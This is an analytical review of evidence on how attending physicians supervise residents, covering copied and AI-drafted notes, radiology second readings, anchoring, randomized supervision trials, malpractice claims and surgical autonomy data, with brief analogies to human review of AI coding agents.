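The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat, but only 3 of 55 of the abdomen and genitals. Some of the unconfirmed findings may have come from an attending's examination, since attendings could add their own findings to the notes and the observers were following the residents. Three of the original twelve residents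 withdrew after they learned the study's purpose. Even so, attendings probably did not check these entries closely before signing them.

### The case for copying, and the evidence of harm

Steinkamp and his coauthors defend copying as a rational response to badly designed software. Each doctor must write a separate note for each encounter, though much of what matters about a patient stays the same. If residents wrote down only what was new, readers would have to piece the story together from dozens of documents. The median record is 4,285 words long, so a doctor seeing ten typical patients would have about 85 pages to review. The researchers want shared documents that doctors edit in place, and warn against simply banning duplication.

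Clinicians make similar arguments. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an academic health center, who valued copying because it was fast and kept a team's account of a patient continuous. Some thought it also improved accuracy, since a doctor who pastes a radiology report can't mistype it. But one called copying a "necessary evil", and interviewees described forgetting to update what they had copied.

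*Internal Medicine Progress Note Writing Attitudes and Practices* (Stewart, Kahn and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier survey in which 91% of doctors who used copying wanted it to continue, though two thirds of them admitted that it might leave more outdated information in their notes. The paper's own survey of four hospitals suggests that the writers of notes like copying more than the readers do. In that survey, 22% of residents thought that carrying notes forward harmed critical thinking, compared with 55% of attendings.

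The claim about speed is uncertain. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics where doctors who copied notes finished their charts no sooner and may have done more of the work after hours. But doctors who have fallen behind may copy more, so that comparison can't show whether copying saves time.

There is little evidence that copying injures patients. In a Seattle study, physicians judged that copied text posed some risk in about one in five pairs of successive notes. The risk was usually minimal and never major, but the main sample had only 88 pairs, so the true rate of major risk could be as high as about 3%. An older study of 6,322 instances of copying, cited by Stewart and colleagues, found high-risk copying in one in ten patients' charts. Both studies rated the risk posed by the text but did not track what happened to the patients.

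Thornton and colleagues did not study effects on care, but Thornton told Reuters Health about one patient who returned to intensive care within days. The patient's chart held so much copied text that the new team couldn't work out the original diagnosis and had to call the previous doctors. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication with readmissions and hospital infections. Sicker patients have longer records, though, and longer records contain more duplication, so copying may not be the cause. Grattan and colleagues also report that banning copying has reduced readmissions, which is more direct evidence, but hospitals have not found bans to be a lasting solution.

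### Whether anyone opened the note

Access logs are more direct evidence of review than the text of the notes. *Use of electronic clinical documentation* (Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2011) reports who opened which notes, based on the logs of an urban academic medical center. Other users never opened 16% of attendings' notes, 8% of residents' notes and 38% of nurses' notes.

The 8% of notes counted as unread is the finding most relevant to countersigning. If an attending signed one of those notes, she did so without opening it, and any statement that she had reviewed it was false. But 8% is not the rate at which attendings sign unread notes. That rate may be lower, because some of the notes may not have needed a second signature, or much higher, because a note counted as read if a nurse or pharmacist opened it and the attending did not.

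The Seattle researchers counted 4,036 views of 250 notes, about 16 per note, so hospital notes do have readers. Notes signed before noon had more readers than notes signed later, and authors signed 29% of notes after 4 p.m. The researchers left out views by doctors on the patient's own team, assuming these were part of writing the note. That suits a study of how notes inform other staff, but it leaves the attending's review out of the count. Readership may also be much lower outside hospital wards. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* found that eye doctors and their staff did very little manual review of past notes.

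Researchers could test countersigning itself by checking the log for whether each attending opened the note before signing it, and for how long. The median note by a resident in Portland in 2022 had 11,092 characters, or about 1,850 words. At 250 words a minute, an attending would need more than seven minutes to read it, and about an hour and a half to read notes of that length for twelve patients. An attending who had the note open for only one minute can't have read it all.

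She would, however, have had time to read the roughly 170 words that the resident typed or dictated. Reading only those would be sensible if the old text were still true, but the text she would skip includes "bladder catheter in place".

Logs and the text of notes can show that an attending didn't read a note, but not that she read it attentively. A long viewing time therefore proves much less than a short one, since she may have opened the note and then answered the phone. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* points out that its logs recorded when a doctor opened a screen but couldn't distinguish deliberate from accidental switches. A missing view is also limited as evidence of poor supervision. An attending who examined the patient and discussed the plan with the resident on rounds may sign the resident's note without opening it. The log shows that she didn't check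 the note, but she may still have supervised the care well.

### Notes that AI drafts from recorded visits

Many doctors now sign notes drafted by an ambient scribe, an AI system that listens to the visit. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Each draft is new text, so comparing it with older notes reveals little, but researchers can compare it with the signed version to see exactly what the signer changed.

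Some doctors change almost nothing in the AI-drafted notes they sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot with editing data for 960 of 7,545 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 15% of the drafts unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of this variation, since the median was 34% in ear, nose and throat clinics and 8% in family practice.

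The share of drafts left unedited is a kind of approval rate, and like other approval rates, it doesn't show how carefully doctors read. If 28% of drafts contained an error, a perfect reviewer could leave the other 72% unedited, so a share of 15% is not evidence of carelessness. Even a share of zero would not show careful reading, because a doctor could reword the first line of every draft and read no further.

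What doctors change is more informative. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), 20 trainees and senior doctors used a scribe for 248 notes and added eight times as many words as they deleted overall. In the typical note they added 50 words and deleted none. They may have found the drafts incomplete more often than wrong, or they may have been better at noticing gaps that mattered to them than errors. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing them and edited the assessment and plan most heavily. Some used the AI only for the sections they considered reliable.

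Omissions are harder for a signer to catch than invented content. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which the omission rate was 3.45% and the rate of hallucinations, or invented content, was 1.47%. A signer can see an invented sentence and delete it, but to notice a missing one she has to reconstruct the visit from memory, which is much of the work the AI scribe was meant to save her. Some omissions are not software errors, because a doctor may see how a patient walks but never describe it aloud.

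Estimates of how many drafts contain errors vary widely. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and two other models tried to refute the important ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one error that survived, depending on the standard applied. Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. The researchers calculate that differences in method alone could produce such a gap. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates may therefore see a difference that comes only from how the errors were counted.

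In one of the errors, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. This error would be especially easy for a doctor to miss when skimming the note before signing, because she would recognize her own words.

Clinicians' own notes are a weak standard for judging these drafts. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared video recordings of 49 visits with the clinicians' notes. Most of the issues patients raised were missing from the notes, and nearly half the notes contained information reviewers could not verify. An AI draft with several omissions may still be more complete than the note it replaces.

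*For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human review is unlikely to work as well on notes from an ambient scribe, which also has to decide what belongs in the note, a harder job than turning speech into text. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, but an ambient scribe's mistakes tend to read smoothly.

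The evidence on residents' use of these tools is mostly about time. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, cite a study of five academic health centers in which residents who adopted scribes saved 94 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time, against an average of 13 minutes for all adopters. They point out that no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate or whether trainees catch the errors in them. An attending who countersigns such a note is relying on a resident's review of an AI draft, for a visit the attending may not have attended. Raka and colleagues propose simulated visits in which teachers plant errors in the AI's draft and count how many the trainee finds. This would measure the trainee's catch rate, which edit counts and access logs do not.

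## Second looks and trials: does closer supervision change the result?

Hospital records don't show whether an attending would have judged a patient differently if she had looked for herself. To find out, some researchers have asked senior doctors to judge a case from the trainee's account and then again after seeing the patient or the scan. Others have randomly varied how closely attendings supervise and measured what happened to patients. The results seem to conflict, because second looks often change the senior doctor's judgment but trials of closer supervision have found no clear benefit.

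### Hearing about the patient, then examining her

In a teaching clinic, the resident usually sees a patient alone and then presents the case to the attending, who can approve the plan from the presentation or see the patient too. In *Supervision in the outpatient clinic* (Gennis and Gennis, 1993), attendings heard the presentation and recorded their impressions of the diagnosis, treatment, severity of illness and resident's performance, then evaluated the patient themselves and recorded their impressions again.

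Gennis and Gennis found that attendings judged patients more seriously ill and rated residents lower after seeing the patients themselves. They also describe changes in diagnosis and management as frequent. The attendings considered seeing the patient valuable for management in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. The 27% may include visits that only confirmed the plan, so it does not measure how often plans changed.

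On balance, the attendings raised their estimates of severity after seeing the patients. If the presentations had been merely imprecise, the attendings would have lowered their estimates about as much as they raised them, so patients seem to have sounded healthier in the presentations than they looked in the room. An attending who relies on presentations would then repeatedly underestimate illness, and hearing more of them wouldn't correct her. However, the study had no independent standard, so we can't tell how often the second judgment was right.

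Seeing the patients doubled the time attendings spent on supervision. An attending who considered 27% of these visits valuable for management would see nearly four patients for each valuable visit (1/0.27 ≈ 3.7). Medicare's primary care exception saves her that time but leaves her dependent on trainees' presentations.

*Clinical supervision of the initial interview*, an older psychiatry study, compared the charts of 78 outpatients whose first interview was directly supervised with those of 78 whose interview had traditional supervision. In the early intake period, more than twice as many directly supervised patients stayed in treatment or successfully completed a short course. They also received milder diagnoses, whereas the clinic attendings had moved toward more serious ones. The researchers selected charts at random rather than assigning supervision at random, so the two groups may have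 differed from the start.

### Overnight scans and the morning reading

Scans suit this kind of comparison because the attending can examine the same images the resident did. At many teaching hospitals, a resident reads emergency scans overnight, other doctors treat patients based on that reading, and an attending reviews the scans in the morning.

Thakral, Wiggins and colleagues (2007), in *Preliminary radiology resident interpretations versus final attending radiologist interpretations*, compared residents' preliminary readings with attending radiologists' final readings for 11,908 examinations at a community hospital over three years. They counted a discrepancy only if someone had to call the doctor who had ordered the scan. Major discrepancies occurred in 2.6% of examinations, or about 310, and acute appendicitis was the most common diagnosis involved. The researchers judged from the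 patients' charts that 92.8% of these discrepancies had no significant effect, 6.9% had some negative effect and 0.3%, or about one patient, had a significant negative effect.

Not all of the 2.6% was due to inexperience. When the hospital's radiologists scored each other's work in peer review, the misinterpretation rate was 2.1%. The attending's reading was also an imperfect standard, because the reviewing radiologists did not always specialize in the type of scan they were checking, as Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues (2005) note in an earlier report on the same project, *Comparison of Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations versus Final Attending Interpretations*.

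Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, found far more disagreement at a hospital trust in Nottingham, England. Over 21 nights in 2022, 11 residents reported 993 CT and MRI scans, and consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) reviewed the reports the next morning. The consultants disagreed in some respect with 14.5% of the reports. In 5.6% of cases, the difference could have changed the patient's treatment.

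Two more studies used other definitions. *Incidence and predictors of discrepancies in radiology resident interpretations of coronary CT* covers residents' assessments of heart arteries in emergency patients. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 14 radiologists, ten of whom already held the title of attending.

| Study | What counted as a discrepancy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
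| Thakral and colleagues | Someone had to call the doctor who ordered the scan | 2.6% of 11,908 |
| Dean and colleagues | Any difference the consultant identified | 14.5% of 993 |
| Dean and colleagues | A difference that could have changed treatment | 5.6% of 993 |
| *Incidence and predictors of discrepancies in radiology resident interpretations of coronary CT* | Preliminary and final reports differed on how narrow the arteries were | 10.7% of 766 |
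| *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* | The reviewer corrected the report | 25% by day and 22% at night, of 8,338 |

The rates differ by a factor of almost ten, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted. A hospital therefore can't judge how good its residents are just by comparing its own figure with a published one.

There is a deeper problem with using these rates to judge either the resident or the attending. With the symbols used earlier, where p is the worker's error rate and d the reviewer's catch rate, and with f for the false-alarm rate,

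discrepancy rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose for simplicity that the consultants raised no false alarms. Nottingham's 5.6% discrepancy rate could then mean that residents made serious errors in 6% of scans and consultants caught 93% of them, or that residents made such errors in 11.2% of scans and consultants caught half. We therefore can't tell from a low discrepancy rate alone whether the residents were skilled or the reviewers inattentive.

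Dean and colleagues followed the patients with discrepant reports for two years through their notes and later scans and found no documented harm. That is reassuring about the errors the consultants caught, but the follow-up didn't cover the 849 scans on which resident and consultant agreed, including any in which both overlooked a tumor. Even for the 56 discrepancies that could have changed treatment, finding no harm is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 5%.

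Of those 56 discrepancies, 45 were findings that the resident hadn't mentioned. Reading the report alone would not have revealed them, just as reading an AI scribe's draft does not reveal what it omits, so the consultant had to search the image herself.

### When the second reader knows the first reading

The Nottingham consultants were reviewing the residents' reports, so they knew what the residents had concluded. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has already heard. Radiologists also use the term alliterative error for one reader repeating another's mistake. If attendings anchor on the resident's report, they will disagree with it less often than if they had read the scan before seeing the report.

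The largest body of evidence on this comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centers. For 34% of the women, software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

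When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first reader's decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible, a drop of about one-seventh. This matters because the centers sent disagreements to arbitration, and a second reader who simply goes along with the first can bypass it. Of the women finally recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. The number of cancers found per woman screened was about the same.

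The comparison is observational, and most centers used only one of the two methods. At the centers that hid earlier decisions, even the first readers, who had none to see, recalled slightly fewer women, so some of the difference may come from the centers themselves. The researchers also excluded trainees, so the readers were experienced specialists, and an attending may defer less to a resident than to a fellow expert.

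When an attending checks a resident's work, a false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, and the evidence on false reassurance conflicts. In England, when the first reader had not recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. This suggests that second readers did not anchor on normal readings.

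A Dutch screening program that Cooper and colleagues discuss had a different result. It detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when she could. The program recalled every woman the readers disagreed about, so a recall by the first reader was enough by itself. The additional cancers found when the second reader could not see that decision therefore presumably came from women the first reader had not recalled. If so, the Dutch second readers did defer to reassuring opinions, unless the first readers also changed how they worked.

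At one specialist neuroradiology service, consultants reported 82% of scans alone and checked a trainee's first report for the other 18%. The scans first reported by trainees accounted for 52 of the 100 errors that the department had most recently reviewed. Errors were thus about five times as frequent when a consultant checked a trainee's report as when a consultant reported alone ((52/18)/(48/82) ≈ 4.9). Anchoring is a plausible cause, but out-of-hours work may also explain some of the difference, because scans done out of hours had more than their share of the errors and trainees may have reported many of them.

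In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers could see the first reading, which came from an AI about half the time. They found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reading had missed. Because no group read the images without seeing the first reading, the study can't separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the images.

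Anchoring makes the resident's discrepancy rate misleadingly low, because the more an attending relies on his report, the less often she disagrees with it. The clinic attendings may have been anchored too, since they had written down a judgment based on the presentation before they saw the patient. But they also knew that the study was about whether seeing patients changed anything, which may have encouraged them to report changes.

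A radiology department could reduce anchoring with little extra work by having the attending record her own reading before she opens the resident's. The English software similarly shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The attending can still use the resident's report afterward, since he may have noticed something she missed.

### A trial of attendings on ward rounds

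A changed reading doesn't necessarily help a patient. *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) describes a randomized trial of whether closer supervision does, run on the general medicine wards of Massachusetts General Hospital. Each of 22 attendings provided both increased and standard supervision, in random order. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents' daily work rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join those rounds.

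The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2017) reproduces, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy data for possible errors and asked ward nurses to report others. Four physicians, who didn't know which arrangement was in force, then decided which incidents were errors, counting both near misses and preventable injuries.

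| | Standard supervision | Increased supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | 85.8 to 133.7 | 76.9 to 104.0 |
| Time interns spoke on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was 15% lower under increased supervision, but if the extra supervision had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in five (P = .21). We therefore can't conclude that supervision reduced errors.

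Nor can we conclude that it didn't. The trial's confidence intervals allow a rough calculation of the range of effects that fit the data. If we treat the two arrangements as independent, the widths of the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.137 for the logarithm of the ratio between the rates:

ln(91.1/107.6) ± 1.96 × 0.137 = −0.17 ± 0.27.

Converted back into ratios, the range is 0.65 to 1.11, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction in errors to an 11% increase. A 15% reduction would be well worth having. On a ward that always has 20 patients, it would prevent about 120 errors a year. But nearly all the incidents in the trial did little harm, according to *See One, Do One, Call Me Later*, Frank's review for medical educators.

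Frank also points out that the researchers planned the trial to detect a 40% difference, a figure they took from a study of pediatric patient handovers. By the same rough calculation, if the true reduction was 15%, a trial of this size had less than a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant result. It would have needed about five times as many patient-days to reach the customary 80%.

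Attendings also did a good deal of supervising under the standard arrangement. Under both arrangements, the attending saw every new patient at the bedside with the residents, which is probably when a second opinion is most useful. Under the standard arrangement, she later discussed the other patients with the residents away from the bedside, in what MDedge calls a "card flip". She may also have examined those patients on her own, since Medicare would not otherwise pay her for the visits. The trial therefore measured what an attending adds by joining rounds on patients she already knows, and it provides little evidence about hospitals where the attending only countersigns.

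Interns (first-year residents) also spoke 14% less when the attending was there, though discussions of established patients took just as long. If a quieter intern keeps a doubt to himself, the attending loses some of the information she came for. She may not notice, because attendings thought the care was better when they were present. They may have been right, but the error count doesn't confirm it.

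### An intensive care specialist through the night

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested adding a senior doctor at night, when residents would otherwise have had none in the unit. For a year, the researchers randomly assigned each week at a Philadelphia hospital to one of two night staffing arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, residents covered the unit and could telephone the daytime intensivists at home.

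Among 1,598 patients, the night intensivist made no measurable difference. Patients left the unit at almost the same rate with and without the night intensivist (a ratio of 0.98, where above 1 would mean quicker discharge with one). In weeks with a night intensivist, 19% of patients died in the unit, compared with 18% in other weeks. The researchers also found no benefit for patients admitted at night, the sickest patients, or those admitted in the months when residents were least experienced.

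This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than the ward trial provides. The confidence interval for discharge, 0.88 to 1.09, makes a speed-up of more than 9% unlikely. The evidence on deaths is less conclusive because the interval, 0.90 to 1.28, still allows for a 10% reduction. In a unit where 18% of patients die, that would save nearly two lives for every 100 patients admitted.

Kerlin and colleagues expected the night intensivists to examine every new patient promptly and write their own notes. On a typical night, the intensivists reported evaluating four new patients and two others. So the trial added an independent look as well as a senior person on site, and still found no effect.

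But residents in the other weeks had to discuss each new admission with an intensivist or a fellow (a doctor training in intensive care after residency) within an hour, usually by telephone. A new team led by intensivists arrived in the morning. The trial therefore compared an expert examination at night with telephone advice followed by an expert examination a few hours later. Delay may matter more where the daytime check is weaker. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 intensive care units in which night intensivists were associated with fewer deaths only in units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day.

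The residents thought that the night intensivist improved care. But fewer than half of those eligible answered the survey, and the researchers admit that they worded its questions positively. As on the wards, doctors had a favorable impression of closer supervision, but the study found no matching improvement in patients' results.

### Supervising from a distance

A simulation in Toronto recorded what passed between the supervisor and the resident when a patient got worse, which neither trial did. *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios* (Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc, 2012) reports that 54 intensive care residents each managed a simulated emergency under one of three randomly assigned levels of supervision by a fellow. The fellow supervised by telephone, came in person after a call, or was in the room from the start. The team's later paper, *Clinical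 supervision and learning opportunities during simulated acute care scenarios* (Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc, 2014), describes these levels more fully.

The researchers recorded and transcribed the conversations and looked for patterns in them. Fellows on the telephone often took control of the case, even though they couldn't see the patient and had to rely on the resident to observe and act for them. When the resident misread the situation, the fellow's decisions got worse too.

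A fellow supervising by telephone can therefore judge only what the resident reports. If the resident says a patient's blood pressure is low because she is dehydrated, when her heart is actually failing, the fellow may reasonably recommend more fluid and make her worse. The fellow's skill protects her only if something in the report sounds wrong. A clinic attending who hears only the resident's presentation is in the same position.

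The study provides evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often. It was a qualitative analysis of themes in transcripts, and the patients were simulated. In real intensive care, a supervisor on the telephone may be able to view the patient's scans and laboratory results from home, which would let her look at part of the case independently.

### Being present and looking independently

These studies suggest that having a supervisor present is different from adding an independent look. A supervisor who is close to the work can answer questions and step in, but she may not check anything herself. For example, a surgeon can watch the monitor in the operating room without noticing that the resident is about to cut the wrong duct. A radiologist working from home can find a fracture the resident missed without ever meeting the resident.

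The second-look studies are the most direct evidence for the value of an independent look. Attendings changed their judgments when they saw the patient or the scan for themselves, and the Toronto fellows made errors when they had only the resident's account. The ward trial mainly increased attendings' presence for patients they had already seen, and it found no significant effect.

No study directly compared a second look with a supervisor's presence, so we can't conclude that the first works and the second doesn't. Both trials added some of each, because the attending on rounds could see the patients as well as listen to the residents, and the night intensivists examined patients too. The studies also measured different things. Researchers who count changed opinions will nearly always find some, but most of the good that a second look does won't show up in a count of deaths.

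The overnight scans suggest the size of the gap between the two measures. Major discrepancies occurred in 2.6% of the community hospital's readings, but only 7.2% of those had a negative effect on the patient. That is about 22 patients in 11,908 examinations, or roughly one in 530. These patients were harmed because the correct reading came in the morning instead of overnight, and the Philadelphia trial examined a similar question about intensivists. In a trial of 1,598 patients with one scan each, about three would be affected, so the trial would show no difference in deaths or length of stay even if every morning reading were excellent.

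The null results are evidence that having an expert review patients a few hours earlier, or adding another review to those they already get, does little for the average patient in a well-staffed teaching hospital. No trial removed expert review altogether, so it may still be valuable, and the results don't show that the hospital could drop it.

For AI agents, the distinction is at most a hypothesis, since none of the trials involved one. A programmer who watches an agent's commands as they run counts as present. If she approves the finished code from the agent's summary, she is in the same position as the fellow on the telephone and takes on any mistake in the summary. Reading or running the code gives her an independent look, though the summary may already have anchored her judgment.

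Software companies could test this by giving reviewers code with planted defects and randomly assigning them to approve it from the agent's summary, watch the agent write it, or examine the code before seeing a summary. Comparing the groups' catch rates and false-alarm rates would separate the effect of watching the work from the effect of examining it, which the hospital trials could not do. Adding a fourth group that reads the summary before examining the code would show how much anchoring on the summary worsens the review.

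## Records of harm: claims, complications and workload

Trials like the one on the Boston wards include few serious injuries, so researchers who want to know how supervision fails when patients are badly hurt have started from records of harm. Some have read insurers' files on malpractice claims. Others have used databases of hundreds of thousands of operations, which cover patients who recovered as well as those who died.

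### What reviewers found in malpractice claims

When a patient demands compensation for an injury, the insurer keeps a claim file containing the medical records and whatever else it learns. *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) drew on a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. One doctor from the relevant specialty read each file, taking 1.6 hours on average. The reviewer decided whether the patient had suffered an injury, considered 17 factors that might have contributed to it, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was that a medical error had caused it. A rating of 4 or higher counted as an error, and a 4 meant more likely than not but a close call.

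The reviewers attributed 889 injuries to error. In 240 of these cases, they judged that a trainee, usually a resident, had played at least a moderately important part. The errors happened between 1979 and 2001, and a third of the 240 patients died.

| Contributing factor | Cases involving trainees (240) | Other cases (649) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judgment | 72% | 69% |
| Any teamwork problem | 70% | 29% |
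| Lack of technical competence or knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| Lack of supervision | 54% | 7% |
| Problem in handing over a patient | 19% | 13% |
| Excessive workload or too few staff | 19% | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a typical trainee case had about four contributing factors. Poor judgment was almost as common in the cases without trainees. Lack of supervision was much more common in the trainee cases (54% versus 7%), but this is partly because an attending normally has no supervisor, so a reviewer could seldom blame her mistake on the lack of one. The same problem affects the gap in teamwork, since the researchers counted supervision as a form of teamwork.

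Of the 129 cases of failed supervision, 106 involved an attending who had failed to supervise. In another 16, both a senior resident and the attending had failed, so a second layer of supervision did not guarantee that a trainee was properly supervised. When a trainee lacked knowledge or skill, the task was most often diagnosis. One surgical resident missed a bile leak after an abdominal operation, and an obstetrics resident failed to recognize that a baby was in the breech position. In four cases the trainee and the attending had communicated poorly by telephone, which was also the weak point in the Toronto simulation.

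An attending who examined these patients might have caught the mistakes, but we can't tell from the files. Singh and colleagues could not rank the factors in a case or tell which ones had led to others, so we can't conclude that better supervision would have prevented 54% of the injuries.

Myers and colleagues later analyzed a larger set of claims from a national database. CRICO's *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (2020) quotes their conclusion that procedures were common in these claims and "often associated with inadequate supervision". Singh and colleagues, however, had found that supervision failures were at least as common in work without procedures. Their evidence suggests that a hospital that tightened supervision only in operating rooms would miss much of the problem.

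*ED a High-Risk Setting for Physician Trainees* reports that 62 of the 581 claims in the later study involved a trainee in the emergency department. Myers suggests that one reason for the risk is that a resident sent there by another specialty may have no attending of his own in the hospital, and the emergency attending may not be supervising him directly either. Both attendings could then be formally responsible for his work without either checking it.

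### Missing denominators and known outcomes

Claims files contain no patients who came to no harm, so they have no denominator. To learn whether missing supervision makes injury more likely, we would need to know how often residents work without adequate supervision when nothing goes wrong. Call that share u. If 54% of harmful cases lacked supervision, the risk without supervision relative to the risk with it is

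(0.54 / u) ÷ (0.46 / (1 − u)).

The claims are consistent with very different effects of supervision, depending on how much of residents' ordinary work is inadequately supervised. If the share is 10%, patients are more than ten times as likely to suffer this kind of injury when supervision is inadequate. If it is 54%, the risk is the same either way. If it is 70%, patients are half as likely to be injured when supervision is inadequate.

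The injuries that lead to claims are also unusual. Bradley, Golan and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Involving Pediatric Trainees*, searched a legal database covering 22 years and found only 56 cases that met their criteria. Of the 34 obstetric lawsuits in *Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Involving Trainees in Obstetrics and Gynecology in the USA*, 18 concerned a permanently disabled baby and eight a baby's death. Patients rarely sue over an extra day in the hospital. When an attending catches a resident's error before it does any damage, there is no claim, so nobody can calculate from claims files how often attendings catch errors.

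Reviewers of a claim also know how the case ended, and people find fault with a decision more readily when they know it turned out badly, which is called hindsight bias. Suppose a resident manages a woman's labor alone at night while the attending sleeps down the hall. Few doctors would call that a lack of supervision if the baby is healthy, but if the baby has brain damage, lack of supervision is an obvious choice for a reviewer with a list of 17 possible factors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that reviewers may have been readier to find an error if they knew that the insurer had paid.

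A second reviewer does not solve the problem. For a tenth of the files, another doctor repeated the review without seeing the first one's conclusions. The two agreed moderately well on whether there had been an error (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But both knew the patient had brought a claim, so they could have agreed because they shared a bias. A better test would hide the outcomes from the reviewers and include files of patients who did well.

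Hindsight bias can also distort the investigation of an AI agent's mistake. A command that deleted a customer database may have looked much like the 200 harmless ones the user had already approved, even if it seems obvious to someone reading the log afterwards that she should have refused it.

### Operations with and without a scrubbed attending

The US veterans' hospitals' surgical database includes operations whether or not they went well, so it has a proper denominator for calculating rates of harm. *Why Not This Case?* explains that the operating room nurse records the level of supervision during surgery, so the entry does not depend on the attending's own account. The nurse notes whether the attending was scrubbed, meaning washed, gowned and ready to operate. An attending who isn't scrubbed can watch and advise but can't take over immediately.

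In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes* (2022), Oliver, Kunac and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million of these operations from 2004 to 2019. In 138,750 of them, a resident operated without a scrubbed attending. The researchers used propensity scores to match nearly all of these with operations that a resident and an attending performed together. A propensity score is the estimated probability that the attending would not scrub, given what the database records about the patient and the operation. Two operations with similar scores should be similarly difficult, at least in the respects recorded.

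The matched patients did about equally well with or without a scrubbed attending. Without one, the odds of dying within 30 days were 1.03 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11), and the odds of a complication were 0.97 times as high (0.95 to 1.00). Oliver and colleagues conclude that efforts to increase residents' autonomy are "both safe and needed".

They describe these operations as performed by residents alone, which is misleading. Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, used the same database and report that when attendings did not scrub, they were still in the operating room 91% of the time and elsewhere in the surgical suite for the rest. Most of these residents were working under what the ACGME would call direct supervision. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens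 when the attending is at home.

Attendings also stayed unscrubbed for easier operations and more experienced residents, as the figures from Kashner and colleagues show:

| | Attending scrubbed (733,997) | Attending not scrubbed (128,428) |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity score of the operation | 19.0 | 13.6 |
| Chest operations | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Urological operations | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Resident in fifth year or later | 48.9% | 53.6% |
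| Patient died within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Patient had a complication | 9.1% | 6.4% |

Kashner and colleagues call the differences between the two groups of operations negligible. But the average complexity score was 40% higher when the attending scrubbed, and anyone who compared only the death rates would conclude that patients are safer when she does not scrub.

Kashner and colleagues mainly asked what would have happened if attendings had stayed out of the operations they scrubbed for, the reverse of what Oliver and colleagues had estimated. Too few operations had been done without a scrubbed attending to provide a match for each of the others, so Kashner and colleagues fitted a regression model that adjusted for the patient's condition, the type of operation, the hospital and the resident's year of training.

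The adjustment reversed the comparison. The model predicts that if the attendings who scrubbed had not done so, about 2 more patients per 1,000 would have died, on top of the 14.5 per 1,000 who did. The interval is wide, from almost no extra deaths to more than 4. The model also predicts that 6 more patients per 1,000 would have had complications, on top of the 91 who did.

Both studies could be right if attendings choose well which operations to scrub for. If they scrub when they are needed and stay back otherwise, adding them to more operations would change little, but removing them from the ones they chose would do harm. The two estimates for deaths are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The confidence intervals for complications do not overlap, which fits the idea that attendings choose well, though the two teams also used different methods.

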